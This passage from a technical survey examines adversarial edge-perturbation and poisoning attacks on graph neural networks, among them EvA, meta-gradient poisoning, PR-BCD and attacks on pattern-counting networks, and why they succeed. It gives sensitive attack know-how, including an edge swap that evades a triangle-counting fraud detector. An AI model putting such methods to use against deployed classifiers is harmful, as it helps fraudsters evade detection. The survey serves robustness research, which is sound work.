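The effect of changing one edge also depends on which other edges change. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) reports many pairs of edges on a citation network where changing either edge alone moves the loss in one direction, but changing both moves it in the other. Gradients miss these interactions because they treat every edge separately. Trying all combinations is impossible, since Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes and there are about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of those pairs.

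EvA therefore searches without gradients. It starts with many random sets of edge changes, tests each on the model, keeps the most damaging, combines parts of them into new sets and alters these at random. In one test on Cora-ML, the number of edges the attacker could change was limited to 10% of the number attached to the attacked nodes. EvA lowered a GCN's accuracy to 42%, while PR-BCD, the strongest earlier gradient attack, lowered it to 59%. For single targets, PR-BCD was better with one change and EvA with two or more, which supports the idea that interactions between changes matter. EvA queries the model many times, and in global attacks it needs the true labels to measure accuracy, so it is more useful as evidence that edge changes can do more damage than gradient attacks achieve than as a model of what an outsider could do.

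### Poisoning by meta-gradients

Nettack finds its changes while holding the model's weights fixed, then checks whether they still work after retraining. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) account for training when choosing the changes. They treat the graph as a setting of the training process and compute the meta-gradient, which measures how the loss after training would change if an edge changed.

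1. Train a linear stand-in like Nettack's for 100 steps on the current graph.
2. Trace the attacker's loss back through all 100 steps to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. Add or remove the edge with the highest meta-gradient in the useful direction, provided that the change passes the degree test.
4. Start again with freshly initialised weights.

This is an untargeted attack on all unlabelled nodes. The attacker does not know their true labels, so the best version uses labels predicted by a model trained on the original graph. On Cora-ML, a GCN misclassified 16.6% of nodes when trained on the original graph and 24.5% when trained on a graph with 5% of the edges (about 400) changed. A simpler attack, whose gradient ignored the graph's effect on training, raised the rate to only 17.2%, so most of the damage depended on accounting for that effect.

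Another experiment separated the effect of the graph from the effect of the weights. A GCN trained on the original graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on a poisoned graph with a quarter of its edges changed. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate on the original graph. This kind of poisoning therefore works mainly by causing the GCN to learn bad weights, unlike in the toy example, where the changed edges distort the average directly.

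Tracing the loss through training takes a lot of memory because the attacker has to store every step. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) suggests using fewer training steps on larger graphs. But Zügner and Günnemann found that using ten steps instead of 100 could make the attack much weaker.

### Attacks on large graphs

Even without poisoning, a gradient attack normally needs one number for every pair of nodes, including pairs without an edge. On Pubmed, such an attack needs about 20 gigabytes of memory. For Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, the adjacency matrix alone would take 24 terabytes.

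PR-BCD, introduced by Geisler and colleagues, considers only a random block of node pairs at a time. Each pair in the block has a probability of being flipped, and a gradient step raises the probabilities that increase the loss. If the expected number of flips exceeds the budget, the method scales the probabilities down. It then keeps the most promising pairs, replaces the others with new random ones and repeats. At the end, it samples several sets of edge changes from the probabilities and returns the most damaging set. Memory use depends on the block size rather than the square of the number of nodes.

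The block can contain a tiny fraction of the graph's node pairs. On a citation network with 169,000 nodes, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* used blocks of a million pairs, about 0.007% of the total. Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD matched the full-matrix version on small graphs. They also ran global attacks on Products and attacked single nodes in a graph with 111 million nodes, where the victim was a network designed for that scale. On Products, changing about 2% of the edges, or more than a million, lowered accuracy below 60%, about the level of a network that ignores the edges.

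Later papers adapted the method to other settings. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) uses it for poisoning, and *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (2026) applies it to graphs in which several transactions can connect the same two accounts.

### Why attacks transfer between models

A grey-box attack succeeds only if changes that mislead the stand-in also mislead the real model. Both models train on the same graph and labels, so they tend to learn similar class scores, which they combine over the same neighbours. In the toy example, three neighbours on the wrong side outweigh two on the right side whatever the exact weights. DeepWalk doesn't average over neighbours, but its random walks follow the same altered edges.

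This transfer is strongest in the Nettack table, where the budget allowed more new neighbours than the target already had. The budget only partly explains the result, because the GCN still classified 61% of targets correctly with random edges to other classes, but only 1% with Nettack's edges. Global attacks can also transfer. In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), transferred changes to 20% of the edges lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 85% to 62%. The accuracy of APPNP, which applies a small neural network first and then averages its outputs over many steps, fell from 86% to 64%. A network that ignored the edges stayed at 65%.

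However, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that attacks generally transfer poorly between architectures, except for those designed on GAT, a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It also found APPNP among the hardest models to mislead, which conflicts with the similar losses for GCN and APPNP above. *Surrogate Representation Learning with Isometric Mapping for Gray-box Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2021) suggests that transfer is weak because different architectures represent the same nodes differently, so the gradients of one are a poor guide to attacking another. *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias* (2023) found that random changes based on class labels beat every gradient attack except the paper's own when the victim was a GAT on a network of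 political blogs.

How well an attack transfers also depends on the dataset. Zügner and Günnemann's poisoned graphs raised DeepWalk's error from 5% to 59% on the political blogs and from 20% to 28% on Cora-ML, but did not change it on Citeseer.

It is harder to measure how much an attacker loses by using a stand-in for the victim model. Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD, which attacked each victim directly, with SGA, which uses a linear stand-in. With a budget equal to half the target's degree, PR-BCD flipped 65% of GCN predictions on Cora-ML and SGA flipped 51%. The gap was also 14 points (57% against 43%) when the victim was a linear model of the same type as the stand-in, so SGA's weaker search could explain the whole difference at that budget. With a budget equal to the full degree, the gap was 14 points on the GCN but only two on the linear model, so the mismatch between stand-in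 and victim probably did matter there.

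## Do the limits of graph convolution explain why the attacks work?

A successful attack shows that a network makes errors, but not which property of the network causes them. Limited expressiveness causes an error only if no setting of the weights would avoid it. This test requires separating two kinds of error. An edge change can alter a prediction that should have stayed the same, or fail to alter one that should have changed.

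### Over-sensitivity and over-robustness

*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) defines both errors by comparing the network with a reference classifier, whose prediction is taken as the correct class of a node in any version of the graph. Both definitions assume that the two classifiers agree on the original graph. If an edge change alters the network's prediction but not the reference classifier's, the network is over-sensitive, and the changed graph is an adversarial example. If the change alters the reference classifier's prediction but not the network's, the network is over-robust.

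The 1-WL limit can directly cause only over-robustness. It makes a network give identical outputs for certain pairs of graphs, whereas an attack that changes a prediction requires different outputs for the original and altered graphs. The limit may still contribute to over-sensitivity indirectly. If an attacker links two nodes that have no neighbours in common, the absence of triangles could mark the new edge as suspicious, but a message-passing network cannot detect triangles. The GCN also mixes a node's own values with its neighbours' in fixed proportions, and this narrower restriction could make it over-sensitive.

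Graph neural networks can be over-sensitive even without an attacker. *Graph Neural Networks Are Not Continuous Across Graph Resolutions* (2026) shows that standard networks can produce very different representations of the same object when two graphs describe it at different resolutions.

### Why edges between classes do the damage

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, worked out which single edge changes harm a simplified GCN. Their first theorem rests on four assumptions:

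- The network has two layers, takes plain averages and has no nonlinearity.
- Each node's features point to its class, equally clearly for every node.
- The nodes around the training and target nodes all have d neighbours. A share h of them belong to the node's own class, and the rest are spread evenly over the other classes.
- The attacker makes one change after training, and this change does not dilute the weights of the existing neighbours.

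When h is at least 1 divided by the number of classes, the level that random wiring would produce, an edge change raises the attack loss only if it increases heterophily, by adding a connection to another class or removing one to the target's own class. Changing the target's own edges does more damage than changing edges farther away.

In a simple example, two classes are scored +1 and −1, and every node has four neighbours, three of them in its own class. For a target of class +1, the first averaging reduces the class signal from 1 to (1 + 3 − 1)/5 = 0.6, and the second reduces it to 0.36. Training compensates with weights that multiply the result by 1/0.36, or about 2.8, which restores a margin of 1. If an attacker connects the target to a node of class −1, the signal falls by 0.04 through the target's own first-layer value and by 0.12 through the new neighbour's. After the multiplication,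 the margin falls by 0.44, so three such edges flip the prediction. Connecting the same node to one of the target's neighbours instead lowers the margin by only 0.11. The weights that restore the weakened signal therefore also amplify whatever the attacker adds.

Zhu and colleagues checked the theorem by letting Nettack change one edge per target. On Cora, Pubmed and Citeseer, all 424 effective changes increased heterophily, and all but one added an edge. But many changes that increase heterophily do no harm. Experiments with random changes fit the same pattern. In *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025), accuracy remained stable when up to 30% of edges were missing, but fell as edges between clusters were added.

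In heterophilous graphs, the effect depends on degree. After one round of averaging, a well-connected node can resemble another class because its neighbours outweigh its own value, while a node with very few neighbours still mostly resembles its own class. The second theorem covers changes that involve a correctly classified node. If either that node or the target has few neighbours, only changes that increase heterophily raise the loss. If both have many neighbours and h is low enough, only changes that reduce heterophily raise it, such as linking the target to a node of its own class.

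The second condition is hard to meet. Snap, a heterophilous patent network with five classes, has a homophily of 0.134. At that level, if the target has 20 neighbours, the formula requires the other node to have at least 31. Nettack almost always used nodes with one or two neighbours, and never one with more than five. On Snap, 65% of its effective changes linked nodes with different true labels, compared with 50% on FB100, a Facebook network close to random wiring. But in every case the GCN had predicted different labels for the two nodes. The attack depends on how the model classifies the new neighbour, even if the model is wrong.

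### A separate weight for a node's own features

If damage arrives through the neighbours, giving them less weight should reduce it. The third theorem by Zhu and colleagues compares the plain average with a layer that computes

(α × own value + (1 − α) × mean of neighbours) × W.

With α = 1/(d + 1), this is the plain average. For any larger α, on a graph with h above the random level, a harmful edge change raises the attack loss by less than it does under the plain average. In the example with four neighbours, one opposing neighbour lowers the margin of a one-layer network by 1/3 at α = 0.2 and by 1/6 at α = 0.5. At α = 1 it has no effect, because the layer doesn't use the graph.

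The theorem does not account for the drawbacks of this protection. It assumes that every node's features identify its class, so a network that ignored all edges would be both perfectly accurate and immune to structural attacks. The theorem also compares single layers, not the two-layer network of the first theorem. Experiments are needed to show whether the design helps when neighbours carry useful information.

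Zhu and colleagues tested six networks that treat a node's own features separately. GraphSAGE and H2GCN keep them in separate columns from the neighbors' features, CPGNN learns how often each class connects to each other class, and APPNP adds a fixed share of each node's own prediction back after each averaging step. GPR-GNN's learned filter includes a coefficient for distance zero, the node itself. The researchers used Nettack to attack 60 random targets in each of three runs, with a budget equal to the target's degree, and trained the networks on the altered graph. FAGCN, the sixth network, gave results between those of GPR-GNN and GraphSAGE on Cora.

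The certified score in the last column of the table comes from randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and takes the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, the method guarantees with high probability that no change up to a certain size can overturn that answer. The score adds up the share of nodes that are both correctly classified and certified, over all combinations of added and removed edges.

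| Network on Cora | Separate weight | Correct before attack (%) | Correct after attack (%) | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | No | 82.8 | 18.3 | 1.40 |
| GAT | No | 84.4 | 13.9 | 1.61 |
| GPR-GNN | Yes | 82.2 | 21.7 | 4.42 |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 82.2 | 36.7 | 2.16 |
| H2GCN | Yes | 82.8 | 38.9 | 3.96 |
| CPGNN | Yes | 81.7 | 47.2 | 1.87 |
| APPNP | Yes | 72.2 | 58.3 | 10.11 |
| No graph | – | 64.4 | 64.4 | – |

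Every network with a separate weight did better than the GCN on both measures, but their ranking differs between the two. GPR-GNN has the second-highest certified score, yet its lead over the GCN under attack is smaller than the GCN's own standard deviation between runs. The rankings may differ partly because the certificates cover fewer than two added edges on average, while Nettack could add as many as the target already had. Nettack also chose its edges using a GCN-like stand-in, so part of the improvement under attack could be because those edges transfer poorly to networks unlike the GCN. The certified gains avoid this problem because they do not depend on a particular attack.

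On the heterophilous graphs, Nettack reduced the GCN's accuracy on attacked targets to 0% on FB100 and 2% on Snap, while the best networks with only a separate weight scored 49% and 25%. But the network without a graph beat all of them on attacked targets in all five datasets. The separate-weight design helped more against an untargeted attack that changed 20% of Cora's edges before training. CPGNN's accuracy over all test nodes was 75%, compared with 65% for the network without a graph and 32% for the GCN, so CPGNN still got some benefit from the edges.

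### Changes to the Laplacian's eigenvalues

Spectral accounts explain the damage through frequencies. A GCN filters patterns according to their eigenvalues, so shifting the eigenvalues changes the filter. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (Lin, Blaser and Wang, 2022) uses this idea in an attack called SPAC. Like PR-BCD, SPAC adjusts the probabilities of edge changes and then samples from them, but it adjusts them to move the Laplacian's eigenvalues as far as possible. It needs neither labels nor access to the model.

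In an evasion attack that changed 5% of Cora's edges, SPAC raised a GCN's error from 18.4% to 22.0%, while random changes raised it to 18.9%. An attack guided by the model's loss raised it to 24.9%. The gap was larger for poisoning, where SPAC reached 22.2% and the strongest loss-guided attack reached 42.7%. Adding the spectral objective to these loss-guided attacks increased the errors to 26.0% for evasion and 48.9% for poisoning. Changes in the eigenvalues therefore help identify which edges matter, but they are usually a poor substitute for the model's loss.

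Two small examples show why eigenvalues alone cannot explain an attack. Replacing the edge b–c with a–c in the path a–b–c produces another three-node path, so the eigenvalues don't change. But if a, b and c start with the values 1, 0 and 0, the GCN average at c rises from 0 to 0.41, because c is now a's neighbour. In the second example, turning two separate triangles into a six-node ring changes the Laplacian's eigenvalues from 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 to 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2, but every output stays the same if all nodes have identical features.

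### Do middle frequencies move least?

*Robust Mid-Pass Filtering Graph Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that a poisoning attack on Cora and Citeseer changed the middle eigenvalues less than the lowest and highest ones. This agrees with the results of Lin and colleagues, whose faster version of SPAC considers only the lowest and highest eigenvalues and still raised the error on Cora to 21.2%.

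To explain the pattern, Huang and colleagues use an approximation for the effect of one new edge. Write μ = 1 − λ, where λ is the Laplacian eigenvalue, and let uᵢ and uⱼ be the pattern's values at the ends of the edge. Then

change in μ = 2uᵢuⱼ − μ(uᵢ² + uⱼ²).

They prove that the expected change is closest to zero for middle frequencies, where μ is near 0. But this can happen because increases and decreases cancel. Suppose the two ends of an edge have values of equal size a, with the same sign half the time and opposite signs otherwise. The average change is −2μa², which is 0 in the middle, but the average size of the change is 2a² at every frequency. Attackers also don't choose signs at random. An edge between nodes with opposite signs moves the smoothest patterns by 4a², the middle ones by 2a² and the most sharply varying ones not at all. In a homophilous graph, the smooth patterns largely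 separate the classes, so this calculation agrees with the result of Zhu and colleagues that edges between classes do the damage.

Huang and colleagues built a network, Mid-GCN, around the filter (αI − N)(I + N), where N is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-connections. With α = 1, the response is λ(2 − λ), which peaks at λ = 1. After a poisoning attack changed 25% of Cora's edges, Mid-GCN was 72.9% accurate and the GCN 47.5%. The distance between the representations of well-connected neighbours also changed less in Mid-GCN, by 2.7% compared with 5.4% in the GCN.

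These gains are weak evidence for the frequency explanation. With α = 0, the response becomes (λ − 1)(2 − λ), which is zero at λ = 1 and strongest for the smoothest pattern. This filter removes the frequencies that are supposed to provide protection. Yet Huang and colleagues report stable accuracy for every α from 0 to 0.7 on Cora and Citeseer with 10% of edges changed. Tuning may explain part of the gains, since they adjusted Mid-GCN's settings but left the GCN at its defaults.

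### Expected instead of worst-case change

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, add what eigenvalues leave out, the features. Earlier stability theory asked how much an edge change could alter the output for the worst possible signal. They ask how much it alters the output on average, for signals like those in the data. If E is the difference between the filter matrices before and after the change, the expected squared change in a filter's output is

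⟨K, EᵀE⟩,

the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices. Each entry of K is the average product of the features at two nodes. For networks with several layers, Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound.

Suppose an attacker connects node u to nodes v and w, whose values are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the filter sums over neighbours. The expected squared change at u is 4 if v and w always agree, 2 if they are independent and 0 if they always disagree. Damaging changes therefore tend to involve the same node and shift its output in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why DICE works. DICE is an older heuristic that removes edges within communities and adds edges between them. When neighbours in the same community have similar values and the communities have opposite ones, both kinds of edge change shift a node's output in the same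 direction.

In the worst case, turning the triangles into a ring changes the output of one GCN layer without learned weights by a vector of length 2/3, for an input signal of length 1. If all nodes have identical features, the output does not change at all. In some tests, an attack based on the expected change was much stronger than one designed for the worst case. With 5% of edges changed in MUTAG, a set of molecules, it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 70% to 43%, while the worst-case attack left it at 69%.

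On Cora, however, 1,000 edge changes lowered the GCN's accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.9%, while random changes lowered it to 78.3%. A large change in a node's representation causes an error only if it moves the node across the boundary between classes, and this attack doesn't use labels to find that direction. The heterophily theorem identifies the direction for homophilous graphs. The spectral accounts are compatible with the theorem, but none of them points to a limit of expressiveness, because in each case the GCN produces a different output for the altered graph.

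### An edge swap that leaves every output unchanged

The 1-WL limit is a proven cause of over-robustness. Replacing the edges a–b and d–e with a–e and b–d turns two separate triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, into the single ring a–c–b–d–f–e. If all nodes have identical features, the 1-WL test cannot distinguish the two graphs, so every message-passing network gives the same output for both. If the correct label depends on whether the graph contains a triangle, that output must be wrong for at least one of them.

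*Neighborhood Structure Configuration Models* (2022) gives a more general rule. Two edges can exchange end nodes without changing the 1-WL colours if the two exchanged nodes share a colour and the two nodes that stay in place also share a colour. The colours need to match only to the depth of the network, so a shallow network permits more swaps than a deep one.

An attacker gains little from this swap against the network itself, because the network could not use the triangles in the first place. If it flagged a group of accounts before the swap, it did so for some other reason and will still flag them afterwards. The swap is more useful against a second detector that counts triangles, because the attacker can lower that count without changing the network's output. The swap also leaves every degree unchanged, so it would pass Nettack's test for plausible degrees. But it only works on accounts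 that the network cannot distinguish. If the accounts have distinctive features, the swap gives nodes different neighbours and can change the output like any other edge change.

### Evidence for over-robustness

Measuring over-robustness requires knowing when a node's correct class changes, so Gosch and colleagues generated graphs from a known distribution. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes, whose mean features are K standard deviations apart. Two nodes are connected with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives about four neighbours per node, as in Cora. The reference classifier picks the more probable class for a newly added node, given its features, its edges and the labels of all other nodes.

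This classifier follows a simple rule. Apart from a small term for missing edges, its score is

Kz + 1.43 × (n₁ − n₂),

where z is the position of the node's features between the two class means, n₁ and n₂ count its neighbours in each class, and 1.43 is the logarithm of 0.63/0.15. At K = 1, the node's own features contribute 0.5 on average, about a third as much as one neighbour. A few edges can therefore change the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of nodes for which this happens when the attacker adds neighbours of the other class.

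| Budget | K = 1 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 edges | 25.7 | 6.2 |
| 3 edges | 46.8 | 14.3 |
| The target's degree | 55.4 | 21.9 |
| The target's degree plus 2 | 99.4 | 51.7 |

The last row is the budget that Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack. On graphs like these with K = 1, a network whose predictions stayed the same under every change within that budget would be wrong for almost every node by the reference classifier's standard.

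Gosch and colleagues found that all the graph networks they tested had this problem. They measured how much of a network's apparent robustness lies beyond the point where the correct answer changes. For a GCN at K = 0.5, the share was 30% against a weak attack, which connects the target to the other-class nodes whose features are most similar to its own. It was 11% against Nettack, because Nettack is stronger and flips the prediction sooner.

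Real graphs have no known reference classifier, so the evidence from them is indirect. On Cora-ML, the median GCN prediction for nodes with a single neighbour withstood more than ten edge changes of the weak kind. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the GCN is over-robust on the most resistant quarter of nodes and shows ordinary over-sensitivity on the least resistant quarter.

Much of this over-robustness arises because the GCN receives the features of a node's neighbours but not their labels. A neighbour from the other class therefore appears to belong to the node's own class if its features are typical of that class. Gosch and colleagues supplied the known labels through label propagation, which spreads them along the edges by repeated averaging. This lowered the GCN's share from 30% to 21% without reducing accuracy. Label propagation uses the same kind of first-order averaging as the GCN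 and cannot count triangles either, so the 1-WL limit did not cause the over-robustness that label propagation removed. The reference rule needs only a node's own features and a count of its labelled neighbours, so a one-layer message-passing network with the labels as input could compute it.

How serious over-robustness is depends on what the edges mean. If a criminal takes over an honest account and starts dealing with other criminals, the new edges are evidence of a real change, and a detector should respond. If a fraudulent account buys connections to honest ones, it is still fraudulent. The reference classifier would change its answer because the graph now makes honesty more probable, but anyone running a fraud detector would count this as a successful evasion. Gosch and colleagues show that large budgets can destroy the evidence in a graph, but attacks with such budgets can still be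 harmful.

### Rival explanations

*Reliance on neighbours.* Zhu and colleagues' results on Pubmed offer the clearest test of whether the GCN's restricted filter causes its over-sensitivity. A network that used only the node features, without the graph, classified 86% of the targets correctly. The GCN classified 85% correctly before Nettack's poisoning and 6% afterwards. Its design is partly responsible, because a GCN cannot stop averaging over neighbours. GPR-GNN can stop by setting every coefficient to 0 except the one for distance zero, which makes it a network without a graph that no edge change can affect. Training did not produce these coefficients, and GPR-GNN's accuracy fell from 86% to 14%. APPNP, whose weight on a node's own prediction is fixed in advance, still classified 79% correctly after the attack.

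GPR-GNN's errors therefore do not reflect a limit of expressiveness, since some setting of its weights avoids most of them. Removing the GCN's restriction is not enough to prevent such errors if training on a homophilous graph favours weights that rely heavily on neighbours. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the networks differ in other ways, but the results were almost the same when Nettack changed the graph only after training.

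*Low degree.* Gosch and colleagues attribute both failures to most nodes having few neighbours, so that a node's class depends on a few edges. Low degree explains why small budgets are enough, and it is a property of the data that affects even the best possible classifier. But high degree doesn't protect a node if the budget grows with it, as in the toy example. Nodes in FB100 have 77 neighbours on average, yet Nettack reduced the GCN's accuracy on its targets from 56% to 0% with a budget equal to each target's degree. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a poisoning attack that changed 25% of edges lowered a GCN's accuracy from 96% to 45% on a network of political blogs, where nodes have 27 neighbours on average.

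On one dense graph in those tests, a GitHub network with about 45 neighbours per node, the GCN's accuracy stayed near 73% however many edges changed. This appears to support the opposite conclusion, and Huang and colleagues attribute it to the density. However, four different methods scored 72.97% or 72.98% at one attack strength, which suggests that they may have predicted the most common class for every node. If so, the stable accuracy is not evidence that density protects against the attacks.

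Ordinary training minimises errors on the unmodified graph, so it does not favour settings that also make the network withstand edge changes. Gosch and colleagues proved that robustness need not reduce accuracy when classifying a newly added node. If the available networks include the best possible classifier, minimising ordinary errors together with both kinds of robustness error leads to a best possible classifier. Training is therefore a plausible cause of the vulnerability, but the theorem does not show that a GCN can represent that classifier or that training would find it. Zhang and colleagues leave training on attacked examples to future work, and the comparison by Zhu and colleagues does not include it. A direct test would train GPR-GNN with and without attacks. If training with attacks shifted weight from the neighbours to the node's own features and removed most of the errors, the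 cause would be the training and not a limit on what the network can represent.

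## Are more expressive graph networks harder to attack?

If the GCN's limits are the main reason attacks succeed, networks without those limits should resist attacks better. The evidence so far is mixed. Networks with richer filters lost much less accuracy than a GCN under a simple attack, but a stronger attack defeated one of them. Networks built to count patterns often miscounted after small edge changes, even for patterns they can provably count.

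### Polynomial filters under DICE

Yan and colleagues compared their network, which uses only filters of order 2, with a GCN and with two networks that learn higher-order polynomial filters, BernNet and JacobiConv. They attacked all four with DICE ("delete internally, connect externally"), which removes random edges within classes and adds random edges between them. The attack needs class labels but no access to the model. The table gives results for Pubmed and WikiCS, a graph of linked Wikipedia articles. Losses are percentages of each network's original accuracy.

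| Network | Pubmed accuracy, unmodified | Pubmed accuracy, 20% of edges changed | Pubmed loss | WikiCS loss, 1% changed | WikiCS loss, 10% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.5 | 67.4 | 23.8 | 7.7 | 26.1 |
| GAT | 88.1 | 69.0 | 21.7 | 3.0 | 19.2 |
| BernNet | 89.5 | 82.4 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.2 |
| JacobiConv | 89.4 | 82.6 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 16.1 |
| Yan and colleagues' network | 89.6 | 85.6 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 9.3 |

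The gap on Pubmed is large, and all the networks had similar accuracy before the attack. But on WikiCS, BernNet lost slightly more accuracy than the GCN when only 1% of edges changed. Both graphs are homophilous, so the comparison doesn't cover heterophilous graphs, where richer filters are most useful.

DICE also spreads its changes thinly. Changing 20% of Pubmed's edges means about 8,900 changes among 19,717 nodes, or 0.9 changed edges per node on average. An attacker with a particular target would concentrate the changes, as Nettack did when it defeated GPR-GNN, another network with a learned polynomial filter, on Pubmed. Other global attacks can also be stronger than DICE. In *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024), a GCN on Pubmed was 79.4% accurate after DICE changed 10% of the edges, but 60.7% accurate after the meta-gradient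 attack changed the same number. On Cora and Citeseer, the GCN's accuracies under the two attacks were within two points of each other.

The comparison also lacks a network that ignores the graph, whose accuracy would not fall under any edge change. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, such a network classified 86% of Pubmed targets correctly, about the same as the best accuracy in the table after the attack, though the two figures are only roughly comparable because the data splits differ. The richer networks may have stayed accurate because they could fall back on each node's own features. Yan and colleagues' network has a separate channel for this purpose.

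### Can a quadratic filter cancel a false edge?

Yan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on cancellation. Suppose an attacker connects a target u to a node v whose neighbours resemble it. The new edge brings v's value to u in one step and the values of v's neighbours in two. Because these values are nearly equal, subtracting the two-hop average from the one-hop average removes most of the false edge's effect.

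The proof uses the filter I − N², where N is the normalised adjacency matrix. This filter has no one-hop term for the two-hop term to cancel, so the false edge changes u's output by about as much as in a GCN, but with the opposite sign. The argument does work for N − N², the two-hop difference that a GCN cannot represent on every graph. The network's middle-frequency filter can produce this difference, but Yan and colleagues tested removing that filter only on unmodified graphs.

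An attacker who knew about the cancellation could avoid it. If the new edge has weight w and v has the value −1, the one-hop average at u changes by −w. If v's neighbours also have the value −1, the two-hop average also changes by −w, and the difference stays at 0. But if v's neighbours have the value +1, the difference changes by −2w, twice the effect on a GCN. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter remains sensitive to nodes that bridge different communities. An adaptive attack would look for such nodes, which DICE will seldom find in a homophilous graph because it chooses nodes without regard to their neighbours.

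Their stability theorem also allows a richer filter to be more sensitive. If an attack changes the Laplacian by at most ε, the output of the filter a₀ + a₁λ + a₂λ² changes by at most

ε (|a₁| + 4|a₂| + |a₂|ε) ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input signal. For the first-order filter 1 − λ, this limit is ε‖x‖. For the two-hop difference, which is λ − λ² in this notation, it is (5ε + ε²)‖x‖. These are upper limits, and the actual change may be much smaller. Still, a quadratic term does not protect a network by itself, because the effect depends on the coefficients that training selects and on the edges the attacker chooses.

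### Attacks on networks that count patterns

A classifier's robustness is hard to measure when changing an edge may also change the correct class. Counting small patterns of nodes avoids this problem because a simple algorithm can compute the right answer for any graph. *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Campi, Gosch and colleagues, 2023) uses this task to test two networks that can distinguish more graphs than the 1-WL test. PPGN, which holds a state for every pair of nodes, can count any pattern of three nodes. I²-GNN, which splits the graph into subgraphs and runs message passing on each separately, can count any pattern of four nodes.

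Campi and colleagues generated 5,000 random graphs, each with 30 nodes in three communities. Two nodes in the same community were connected with a probability of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, depending on the community, and two nodes in different communities with a probability of 0.1. This gives about 70 edges per graph if the communities are equally large. The networks learned to count induced copies of several patterns, including triangles, four-cycles and chordal cycles (four-cycles with one diagonal). Each network was trained five times on 30% of the graphs, with different starting weights each time.

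Both networks counted triangles and four-cycles well on unmodified test graphs. I²-GNN's average errors were 0.007 for triangles and 0.25 for four-cycles, and PPGN's were 0.014 and 0.23. GIN, an ordinary message-passing network, had errors of 2.6 and 6.3.

For each trained model, the attack started from 100 test graphs on which the model's output, rounded to a whole number, was correct. The attack could change up to 1%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the average number of edges, or roughly one to 18 edges. It changed one edge at a time, testing candidate changes on the model and keeping those that caused the largest errors. An attack succeeded if the rounded output became wrong and the error more than doubled. For example, if the output was 12.4 for a true count of 12 before the attack and 13.6 for a true count of 13 afterward, the rounded output would be wrong, but the attack would not count as a success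 because the error rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

The true count stays known because an edge change affects only copies of the pattern that contain both ends of the edge. These copies lie within d steps of either end, where d is the largest distance between two nodes in the pattern. Recounting that small region before and after the change and adding the difference to the old total therefore gives the new count. For example, connecting two unconnected nodes that share three neighbours creates three triangles. Adding a diagonal to an induced four-cycle replaces it with a chordal cycle.

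Campi and colleagues allowed three sets of changes. The first was limited only by the budget. The second included only changes that kept the number of copies the same, although one copy could disappear if another appeared elsewhere. The third included only changes that kept every original copy and added no new ones. The table gives the success rate averaged over the range of budgets, where 1 means every attack succeeded at every budget.

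| Allowed changes | Network | Triangles | Four-cycles | Chordal cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | PPGN | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Any | I²-GNN | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Same number of copies | PPGN | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Same number of copies | I²-GNN | 0 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Same copies | PPGN | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Same copies | I²-GNN | 0 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

PPGN's high failure rates on four-node patterns are consistent with the theory, because its guarantee covers only three-node patterns. I²-GNN's failures on four-cycles and chordal cycles are more informative, since some setting of its weights should be able to distinguish graphs with different counts. In the bottom row, both the correct answer and the copies of the pattern stayed the same, so these failures are over-sensitivity in a network that is expressive enough for the task.

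Triangles are an exception. I²-GNN withstood every attack that preserved the triangle count, even though attackers could choose from an average of about 205 such changes among the 435 possible single-edge changes. Training can therefore find a robust solution for at least one pattern.

Many of the altered graphs also misled models trained from different starting weights. With any change allowed, these transferred attacks on four-cycles succeeded at an average rate of 0.87 against PPGN and 0.63 against I²-GNN. When the graph's four-cycles had to stay the same, the rate against I²-GNN fell to 0.23, so many of its failures under this constraint were specific to one training run.

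Campi and colleagues show that a network able to represent a count can still count incorrectly on slightly altered graphs. Their results do not show that expressive networks are easier to attack than ordinary ones, because the study did not attack GIN, which seldom counts correctly even on unaltered graphs.

### Graphs of a different density

The altered graphs that misled all five models tended to have unusual counts, and those with preserved counts tended to have more edges than the originals. This suggests the networks had learned rules that worked only for graphs like those in training. Campi and colleagues tested this without an attacker. They trained both networks on random 10-node graphs in which each pair of nodes was connected with probability 0.3, then tested them on graphs where the probability was 0.8. The table shows average errors in the count.

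| Network and pattern | Trained and tested on sparse graphs | Trained on sparse, tested on dense | Same, with last layers retrained on dense | Trained and tested on dense graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
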